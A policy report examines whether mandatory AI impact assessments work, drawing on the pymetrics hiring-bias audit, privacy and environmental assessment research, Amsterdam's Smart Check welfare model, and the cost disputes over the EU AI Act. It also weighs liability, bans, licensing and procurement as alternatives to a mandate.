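An employer can also do everything the law requires and still get a misleading result. The best evidence comes from pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants on how they played online games. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend", and employers usually rejected those marked "do not recommend" without further review.

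Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. They applied the US government's usual test for adverse impact, the "four-fifths rule". Under this test, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if a group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which is above the threshold for adverse impact, and the company's researchers had published similar results. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because US guidelines apply the rule to each job. Of the 772 positions where enough applicants had given their race to allow this test, 82 (10.62%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

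Averages across jobs can hide unequal treatment within them. The researchers point out that software that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend both sexes equally often overall. In the pymetrics data, even grouping the jobs by occupation hid nearly all of the problem, and only architecture and engineering still fell below the line.

The 10.62% figure is conservative. Among 772 tests, a few will look significant by chance, so the researchers used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5% of the positions flagged. Without it, 136 positions (17.6%) failed. A regulator investigating one employer might reasonably use the uncorrected test, since it would be examining only that employer's jobs, not all 772.

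About a quarter of all Black applicants' applications went to the affected positions. If the software had recommended those applications at the same rate as the most favoured group's, it would have recommended 11,513 more of them.

Worryingly, an auditor could calculate the 0.90, the employer could post it, and both would have complied with Local Law 144. The city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and position-level ratios. The company had also tried to remove bias from every model before release, and outside researchers whose study it funded supported this for the seven models they inspected. Disparities still appeared in use, which shows that testing before launch does not replace checking real results afterwards. The people who applied for a given job may have differed from those in the test data.

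The data also showed a harm that the vendor could detect but no single employer could, because an employer assessing its own hiring would see only its own rejections. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The researchers ran a sample of applicants through 495 of the company's models and found that each applicant would have been recommended by at least 52, so none of them was unsuitable everywhere. But an applicant who kept to a plausible range of jobs would need 25 applications, instead of 10, to be almost sure of one recommendation.

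The study is limited because only about 40% of applicants gave their race and because it measured recommendations, not job offers. Adverse impact is also not automatically illegal, because an employer can defend a test that is relevant to the job. The records end before New York began to enforce its law, so they can't show whether the law has changed anything.

### What privacy professionals say about their own assessments

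There is little evidence on how well privacy assessments work, even though organisations have been doing them for much longer than AI assessments. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) lists nine earlier studies based on interviews or focus groups. Only three begin to deal with the GDPR's effects, and one of those uses data collected four months before the law applied.

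The researchers interviewed 26 people from 17 countries for about an hour each between February and April 2025. The interviewees were lawyers, consultants, data protection officers and others who carry out or check privacy assessments, and 19 of them worked in Europe.

Few organisations followed an established method. They mostly made up their own procedure or adapted one to the way they already worked. This can be reasonable, because a hospital and a furniture shop have different problems, but it makes assessments hard to compare. Nobody can tell which methods work if hardly anyone uses them as written.

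The interviewees also thought that assessments neglected the interests of the people whose data was used. The GDPR asks organisations to seek those people's views only "where appropriate", which organisations can easily take to mean never. Assessors also rarely considered conflicts between different kinds of protection. The housing office would soon face such a conflict, because it needs to record applicants' ethnicity to check whether its software ranks ethnic groups fairly, but a privacy assessor would prefer it not to hold that information.

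Many of the professionals expected that they would build the EU's new fundamental rights assessment on top of the data protection one, and some liked the idea of a single assessment that covered everything. They also worried about fatigue, and staff who have to describe the same software on several forms will probably copy their earlier answers.

Wairimu and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own professional networks and then through referrals. People recruited this way probably care more about privacy than most, so practice elsewhere may well be worse. However, the researchers did not read the assessments, and professionals' opinions are only indirect evidence of their quality. Das and colleagues showed with the visa triage system that even a complete form can miss what matters.

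Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's older comparison of two US federal agencies suggests that having a strong privacy office leads an agency to take assessments more seriously. Both agencies planned to put radio chips in travel documents and had the same legal duty to assess the effect on privacy. The Department of Homeland Security had a privacy office with its own experts and some standing inside the agency, and it took the assessment much more seriously than the State Department, which had no comparable office. Two agencies are very weak evidence on their own, but the finding matches what employees at the streaming company said about needing trained people and time.

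### Ten European companies try out a draft rule

The nearest thing to a trial of a mandatory AI assessment is Open Loop, a programme that Facebook (now Meta) set up to test policies before governments adopt them. In a project it reported on in 2021, ten European companies followed a draft rule requiring them to assess the risks of an automated decision system, using a guide that explained how. Each company applied the rule to one of its own products and then told the organisers what had worked.

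The companies found the exercise useful. It led them to risks and safeguards they might not have considered otherwise, but they wanted more specific guidance on how to identify risks and choose safeguards. The classroom study had a similar result, but this one is somewhat more convincing because the products were real.

The trial is still weak evidence for a law. The ten companies volunteered, so they were probably more willing than most. They had help and faced no penalty if they found something awful. There was no comparison group of similar companies without the rule. The sponsor was also a company that such a law would regulate, although it isn't obvious which result it would have preferred. The trial shows that small companies can do an assessment and learn something from it, but it wasn't designed to test whether their customers were better off afterwards.

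### Whether environmental assessments changed projects

Environmental assessments are more than fifty years old, so their record is the best guide to what a mature system might achieve. Researchers usually compare the first version of a project with the version that the authorities approved, or ask planners and developers what the assessment changed. In a 2004 review of this work, Matthew Cashmore and colleagues concluded that assessments had a fairly limited influence on project design and approval decisions. Developers make changes, such as moving an access road or restricting work at night, but they seldom abandon a project because of an assessment.

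The forecasts have a mixed record too. Paul Culhane compared 239 predictions from 29 US impact statements with what later happened. Fewer than a third were clearly right and few were clearly wrong, but many of the rest were too vague to be proved wrong. An AI assessment that predicts "some risk of unequal outcomes" will be similarly hard to disprove.

These studies may understate the effect of assessments. A company that knows it will have to publish the damage its road would do to a marsh may route the road around the marsh from the start, so the assessment appears to have changed nothing. The studies may also overstate the effect. If a developer moves a road because neighbours threaten to sue, a planner might still credit the assessment.

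It isn't clear whether to expect AI assessments to change projects more or less than environmental ones do. They might change less, because environmental assessments are backed by permits, public comments and courts, and most AI assessments have none of these. But changing a line of code is much cheaper than moving a motorway, and the housing vendor could have stopped filling in blank incomes within an afternoon.

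### Systems that changed or stopped

The clearest of a few documented cases is from Amsterdam, which built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for closer investigation. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on it in 2025, after the city gave them unusually good access.

The city tested the model for bias and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, so the developers adjusted the training data until the gap shrank. The city also consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the project. In a pilot on real applications, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, so the city dropped it.

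The decision came from a pilot that measured the results and from politicians who were prepared to write off the money. A form doesn't deserve the credit, because on paper the bias had been fixed. An assessment can make both such a pilot and such willingness more likely by requiring a test before launch and naming someone who has to look at the outcome, roughly as the housing office did with its 200 files.

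Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would withdraw features of its facial analysis service that guessed people's emotions, age and gender. The announcement followed a review under its internal standard for responsible AI, which requires impact assessments. Outsiders can't tell how much the assessment contributed, since the features had been criticized for years. Nor can they tell how much assessment contributed to the improvements that Ashar and colleagues report from the streaming company.

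### What nobody gets to see

Known cases are a poor guide to how often assessments work, because many cases never become public. If the housing office reads its assessment and decides not to buy the software, there is no launch or harm to report. Canada's publication rule has the same effect, because a project that a department abandons halfway may leave nothing on the portal. The published assessments are largely for systems that somebody approved, so a reader could easily conclude that assessments never stop anything.

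Failures become public more easily because the people they hurt complain and journalists investigate. Companies also publish the successes that make them look responsible. These biases distort the public record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

Comparing organisations that do assessments with those that don't wouldn't solve this. The ones that volunteer are probably more careful in other ways, so they might cause less harm even if the assessments had no effect. Or they might appear to cause more harm, because they look for problems and record them.

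Nearly all companies' assessments are private, and so are the complaints and error rates that researchers would need to check them. The pymetrics study was possible only because the vendor agreed to share its records under a contract that gave it no veto over the findings. That access ended on 31 December 2025, and few vendors have made a similar offer.

Canada's levels could in theory be used to test whether outside review reduces complaints. Under the current scoring, a system with 43 points needs no outside review and one with 44 does, although the two may be almost identical. If systems just above the boundary later drew fewer complaints than those just below it, the review would be a likely reason. But only a handful of the published systems can be that close to the boundary, and departments have some control over which side their systems fall on.

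A simpler approach would be for Canadian departments to publish two questionnaires that should already exist, one from the design stage and one from just before launch, with a note of what changed and why. Anyone could then see which safeguards were added in between. A first version with no second would also show that a project had stopped, and somebody could ask the department whether the assessment contributed.

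## The arguments for and against making assessments mandatory

Nobody has measured how much harm a mandatory AI assessment prevents, so lawmakers who want to require one have to rely on arguments. The main argument has four premises:

1. Organisations that use AI don't bear the full cost of the harm it does.
2. Preventing a harm usually costs less than repairing it.
3. People outside the organisation lack the information to find the harm themselves.
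4. The organisations that most need an assessment are the least likely to do one voluntarily.

If all four premises are true, organisations that aren't required to do assessments will do too few and skip many of the important ones. Some premises have much better support than others.

A housing office doesn't bear all the harm its mistakes cause. If its software ranks a family too low, the family waits another year and the office's budget stays the same. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses legal scholar Jack Balkin's argument that algorithms push harm onto third parties, for instance by discriminating against them or damaging their reputations. But a music service that recommends bad songs loses subscribers, so it already has a reason to look for the fault. People who need a flat, a job or a benefit usually can't go elsewhere, which favours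 making assessments mandatory only for decisions of that kind.

Preventing harm from an AI system often costs less than the harm itself, but a mandate also covers harmless systems. If an assessment costs €20,000 and can prevent a harm that would cost €500,000, it must prevent such a harm in at least one system in 25 to pay for itself. That rate is plausible for software that ranks people and very unlikely for a spelling checker. Assessments also prevent only the harms that somebody foresees. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the researcher Christian Sandvig told Canadian members of parliament that the group of unforeseeable harms is "quite large", which is a good reason to require monitoring after launch as well.

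The best-supported premise in the case for a mandate is that outsiders lack information about AI systems. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint alleging that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. Katyal quotes the ACLU's lawyer on why victims were hard to find: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Sandvig and three other researchers wanted to test property and job sites with invented profiles, but feared prosecution for breaking the sites' terms of use. They sued, and in 2020 a court held that their plans would not be a crime. However, a mandate gives outsiders the missing information only if some of them can read the assessment.

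An EU official told Tech Monitor that protecting people's rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". Careless organisations are plausibly the least likely to volunteer for an assessment, but this premise has the weakest evidence, because an organisation that skips the assessment leaves nothing to study. The premise is also a problem for supporters of a mandate, because an organisation too careless to volunteer will probably do a compulsory assessment carelessly.

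### What the EU expected its rules to cost

The most detailed cost estimates come from the European Commission's work on the AI Act. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), written by the body that checks the quality of the Commission's own impact assessments, reproduces these figures:

| Cost for each high-risk system | Estimate | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000, once | Provider |
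| Verifying compliance, where an outside body must check | €3,000–7,500, once | Provider |
| Human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year | Deployer |

The Commission assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop. Its outside consultants had estimated the cost of compliance at about €30,000 a year, or roughly 17% of that investment, according to DataGuidance. The Commission reduced this estimate in three steps. It left out about €10,700 for accuracy and robustness, reasoning that competent companies already do this work. It treated about €7,800 for human oversight as a running cost for the deployer. It then took roughly a third off the remaining €10,800 for other work that companies would do anyway. For this reason, Haataja and Bryson (2021) warn readers in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* to treat the two sets of figures separately.

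It is defensible to argue that mandatory assessments would be cheap because companies already do most of the work, but this weakens the case for the law, since the rules would then change little. The rules could change much more at companies that don't already do the work, but they will also cost those companies more. Some companies may be in each group, so an average across all of them is a poor guide to the careless ones that the law most needs to reach.

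Benjamin Mueller gave far higher figures in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20% and a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS, the research institute that led the consultants' study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It thought Mueller had applied the study's 17% cost estimate to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Correcting this alone reduces the €31 billion to about €3 billion.

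The €400,000 figure is harder to dismiss. CEPS thinks Mueller got it by adding €330,000, CEPS's top estimate for creating a quality management system, to €71,400 for a year's maintenance. Such a system consists of company-wide procedures for designing, testing and documenting products, and a provider that already has one avoids most of the cost. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because most companies that make AI already had such a system, and called including it "misleading". In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked for a new study of the costs and doubted that only 10% of systems would be high-risk.

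A start-up without such procedures would pay at least €193,000 by CEPS's estimates, more than the €170,000 it would spend on developing an average system. A company with ten products could spread the same sum across them, at €19,300 each. So Mueller's total is badly exaggerated, but he was right that the fixed costs could hurt small new providers. The Scrutiny Board had the same worry. It rejected the Commission's first draft and approved the second, but still complained that the Commission had not clearly justified its cost levels or given their sources. The Commission listed the main benefit, fewer risks to safety and rights, as "not quantifiable", so nobody could weigh it against the costs.

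Industry groups have since published higher figures. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a study by the German AI Association that puts the annual cost at €300,000, mostly for certification. In a later statement, the association (KIBV, 2026) describes a mid-sized company that spent "enormous resources" on compliance without improving its product. KIBV calls such cases representative, but it gives only two examples and lobbies for AI companies.

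None of these sums is the cost of a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require one, and the deployers who must now carry one out don't need a quality management system. If the housing office spent 15 staff days at €400 a day, plus €6,000 on workshops with applicants, its assessment would cost €12,000, or €1.33 for each household on the list.

### Objections that depend on the design

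Critics also argue that paperwork displaces safety work. In a small team, the engineer who fills in the form is often the one who would otherwise test the software, so ten days of writing can mean ten fewer days of testing. How much this matters depends on what the form requires. The housing office's test on 200 old applications was safety work, and a sensible rule would allow the results in place of several pages of prose.

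Vague duties can do just as much harm, because a company that can't tell what the law requires may drop a useful system. If the housing software would have found the neediest families sooner, dropping it harms them. The dispute over Colorado's new rules is an example, even though the state no longer requires an assessment. The October draft presumes that software "materially influenced" a decision if a reviewer looked at its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that a reviewer who independently agreed with the software would trigger the presumption too, which gives companies less reason to pay for careful review.

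Crenshaw has a point, since a good reviewer will often agree with good software. But if the state dropped the presumption, a company could just assert that its reviewers think for themselves. The draft lets a company rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, and the share of cases in which reviewers disagreed with the software would be useful evidence. Crenshaw also complains that Colorado has published no analysis of what the rules will cost. The state should publish one, and it would probably show that disclosure is costly too, because companies would have to name the sources of the personal data they use, including sources that only their vendors deal with.

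Duplication is a problem when two laws require companies to assess the same thing. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the EU's July amendments reduced the overlap between the AI Act and product safety law, which businesses had called a "double burden". Discrimination law shares some aims with assessments but applies at a different stage. Selbst, a legal scholar, uses the examples of a biased hiring tool, an unexplained loan refusal and an unsafe medical system to show that existing law is hard to apply when the public knows so little about how companies build these systems.

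Every mandate also needs a rule about which systems it covers, and such rules become outdated. A list of regulated uses can be out of date within a year, while a broad question such as "Who could this harm?" stays relevant for longer. The Scrutiny Board asked the Commission how a changing list of high-risk products could give companies legal certainty.

| Objection | What a better design can fix | What remains under any mandate |
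|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free templates and shorter forms for small firms | Somebody pays to assess systems that turn out to be harmless |
| Paperwork | Test results instead of essays | Some staff time goes on records |
| Vagueness | Worked examples and advance rulings | Borderline cases need a judgement |
| Duplication | One document for several laws | Different laws still need some different questions |
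| Ageing | Open questions and regular updates | The trigger can miss a new use |

These improvements also have drawbacks. If a law exempts small landlords, their tenants lose the protection, although a bad ranking hurts them as much as it hurts other tenants.

### The dispute over Europe's delay

*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported in June that banks were pleased when the EU postponed its high-risk rules. They still had to be ready to tell customers about chatbots from August. The European Commission had warned that late standards could raise the cost of compliance, and a bank can reasonably not want to pay before the standards exist.

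That reason applies much better to providers' technical duties than to the FRIA. A bank can describe who its credit model could harm without a harmonised standard, but it needs information from the model's provider and an authority to send the result to, so some delay was probably unavoidable. Still, the EU could have started the FRIA requirement earlier than the rest, at least for deployers that build their own systems and already have the information.

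Civil society groups opposed the delay from the start. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) argued that the EU should reject calls to "stop the clock" outright and make the FRIA more robust. A duty that begins in December 2027 does not help an applicant whom the software ranks too low earlier that year.

In *AI Omnibus*, ECNL welcomes the survival of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), a win for campaigners after some industry actors proposed removing it. ECNL also supports letting deployers refer to their data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in the FRIA, but warns that DPIAs don't in practice cover all fundamental rights. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi is more worried that the reference will become a shortcut. A housing office, for example, could easily cite its DPIA and overlook the people who never gave it any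 data.

The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) adds that the Commission proposed these changes without a comprehensive study of their effects. This is awkward because the EU requires housing offices to study the effects of their decisions in advance. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promises savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of digital laws. The centre calls the estimates one-sided because negative effects could outweigh the savings.

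### How a firm's incentives shape its assessment

Selbst accepts much of the case for a mandate. He thinks assessments are most useful when the people building a system know the most about it and are the only ones who can study its effects, yet have too little reason to do so. But the same people then have to carry out the assessment, and their employer's priorities will influence how they do it.

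The housing vendor's assessment could go wrong even if nobody lies. No legislature can list every question worth asking about every system, so the law has to leave the vendor some freedom in what it assesses. The vendor's lawyers might then consider who could sue the company instead of who the software could harm. They would look hard at sex and ethnicity, which discrimination law covers, but give little attention to people paid in cash, whom the law doesn't protect as a group. The vendor might set up a review committee and a training course, which would look like compliance to a regulator, while the software went on filling blank income boxes with the city average. Selbst discusses this tendency as "legal managerialism".

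He concludes that a mandate will improve the design of systems only in organisations that feel a social obligation and want to do more than comply. But he thinks a mandate can still be worthwhile, whatever the organisation's motives, because it produces information for the public and for future laws. For example, if forty vendors had to record how they treat missing answers, a regulator might discover that thirty of them fill in an average, and then forbid it. Even if only ten vendors answered honestly, that might be enough to reveal the problem.

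The best reason to require assessments from companies that don't care about them is that regulators can learn from them, but this depends more on honesty than Selbst's conclusion suggests. A vendor that fears lawsuits can write that it "handles missing values using standard methods", and the regulator learns nothing. The law would have to require specific facts, and someone would have to return evasive answers to the vendor.

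Selbst doesn't expect assessments to be sufficient. He also says reformers may get only one chance to pass a law, so a weak mandate could use up the support for a stronger one. Colorado lawmakers did revisit their law, but they removed the assessment requirement.

### A duty to write and a duty to act

An organisation can identify a serious harm in an assessment, describe it accurately and go ahead anyway. The US Supreme Court has interpreted federal environmental law as requiring an agency to study the damage a project would do, but still allowing the agency to approve it. Katyal describes a similar weakness in the racial impact statements that some US states prepare for proposed criminal laws. Legislators can read that a bill will disproportionately affect minority groups and pass it unchanged.

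Her own proposal, a "human impact statement" for companies that use algorithms, begins with a substantive commitment to fairness and accountability. A person other than the programmers is responsible for compliance. The company examines both the algorithm and its training data, before and after launch. Before launch, it has to:

- identify the groups that the system could affect;
- work out how uncertainty and statistical error affect each group;
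- study whether the decision would put any of them at a disadvantage;
- look for reasonable alternatives that discriminate less, including a different thing to predict;
- examine each alternative in enough detail for reviewers to compare them;
- name the option it prefers and explain why.

The last three would make a big difference to the woman who sleeps at her sister's flat. On an ordinary form, the office could note that the software may rank her too low and do nothing more. Katyal's proposal would require the office to compare the software with other options, such as ranking people in her position by hand or predicting something other than shelter stays. Anyone who read the statement could then see which options the office rejected and why.

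The office could still choose the option that is worst for her. Katyal expected little from legislators, so she wrote for private companies, and the statement she proposes is voluntary. A public commitment mainly lets critics quote it. She admits that the work could be slow and expensive, and that an assessment without firm principles may become "a mere procedural tool". Partly for this reason, she wants to protect employees who reveal what their company is doing. She points to a 2016 US law that gives whistleblowers some immunity when they disclose trade secrets.

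A legal duty to fix the harms an assessment finds would be stronger, but it would give organisations a reason not to look for them, because a vendor that must fix every harm it records can save money by recording fewer. The law would therefore also need to require particular tests or an outside check. Somebody would also have to decide which fixes are reasonable. For example, the 60 flats that the housing office sets aside for people staying with relatives would otherwise go to other households, and a judge is not obviously better placed than the housing director to choose between the two groups.

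A workable compromise would be to require the office to adopt any alternative that greatly reduces a serious harm at modest cost, or publish a reason for not doing so, which an outside body could reject. In the EU, providers must act on the risks they find, while the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) mostly requires deployers to describe them.

### Alternatives to a mandate

Governments have other ways to deal with the same harms:

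| Approach | When it works | Who has to find the harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory assessment | Before use | The organisation | It can record the harm and carry on |
| Liability | After the harm, though fear of it can work earlier | The injured person | Many victims never find out |
| Ban on a use | Before use | Lawmakers | It also stops harmless versions |
| Licence | Before use | A regulator | It is slow and needs many experts |
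| Disclosure and human review | After a decision | The person affected | It corrects one case at a time |
| Legal protection for voluntary assessment | Before use, if the firm chooses | The organisation | A poor assessment may earn protection |
| Procurement conditions | Before purchase | The buyer and vendor | They don't reach private deals |

Liability adds almost no cost to harmless systems, but it may not deter a vendor when few people discover a fault. Suppose a fault costs 100 applicants €5,000 each, and the vendor could fix it for €50,000. If all 100 could sue and win, the vendor would owe €500,000, so fixing the fault first would be cheaper. If only three discovered the fault, the vendor would owe €15,000, and leaving it alone would be cheaper. Larger damages or group lawsuits would bring the amount owed closer to the total harm, but someone would still have to discover the fault.

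Bans make most sense for uses of AI that would be unacceptable in almost any form. Selbst thinks facial recognition may justify going straight to stricter rules. When the Commission drafted the AI Act, it considered campaigners' request to ban AI in allocating social security benefits. It decided against a ban because, with safeguards, such systems could help authorities allocate scarce resources better. That reasoning depends on the safeguards working, so the argument for a ban becomes stronger if assessments and other checks turn out to be mere formalities.

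Under a licensing system, a company has to convince a regulator before anyone uses its AI system, much as drug companies do with a new medicine. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, but it takes a lot of staff. A regulator that spent ten working days on each of 5,000 systems a year would need about 230 people. Licensing therefore suits a small number of very dangerous systems better than it suits all software that ranks applicants.

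A right to an explanation and human review helps people who already suspect a mistake. Legal protection for firms that assess voluntarily, as in Texas, costs the state little and appeals most to companies that fear lawsuits. That protection should depend on the quality of the assessment, or injured people will lose their claims because a company filled in a form. Governments can set procurement conditions without a new law. A city can refuse to buy software until the vendor produces an assessment. A vendor that has done this for many cities can also show its assessments to private landlords, though it doesn't have to.

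Governments can also combine these tools. Open Rights Group's *AI and the UK Public Sector* (2026) pairs assessments before deployment with authorisation for each use, periodic audits, mandatory incident reports and sunset clauses, under which permission expires unless someone renews it. Incident reports would help with harms nobody foresaw, and a sunset clause would force the housing office to review its software again even if nobody had complained.

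Assessments and liability are hard to combine. An assessment can show a court that an office knew about a harm and ignored it, which makes a lawsuit easier to win. The office's lawyers may therefore advise staff to write as little as possible. A law could reduce this problem by treating the office more leniently for a harm it recorded and tried to fix than for one it should have found but left out.
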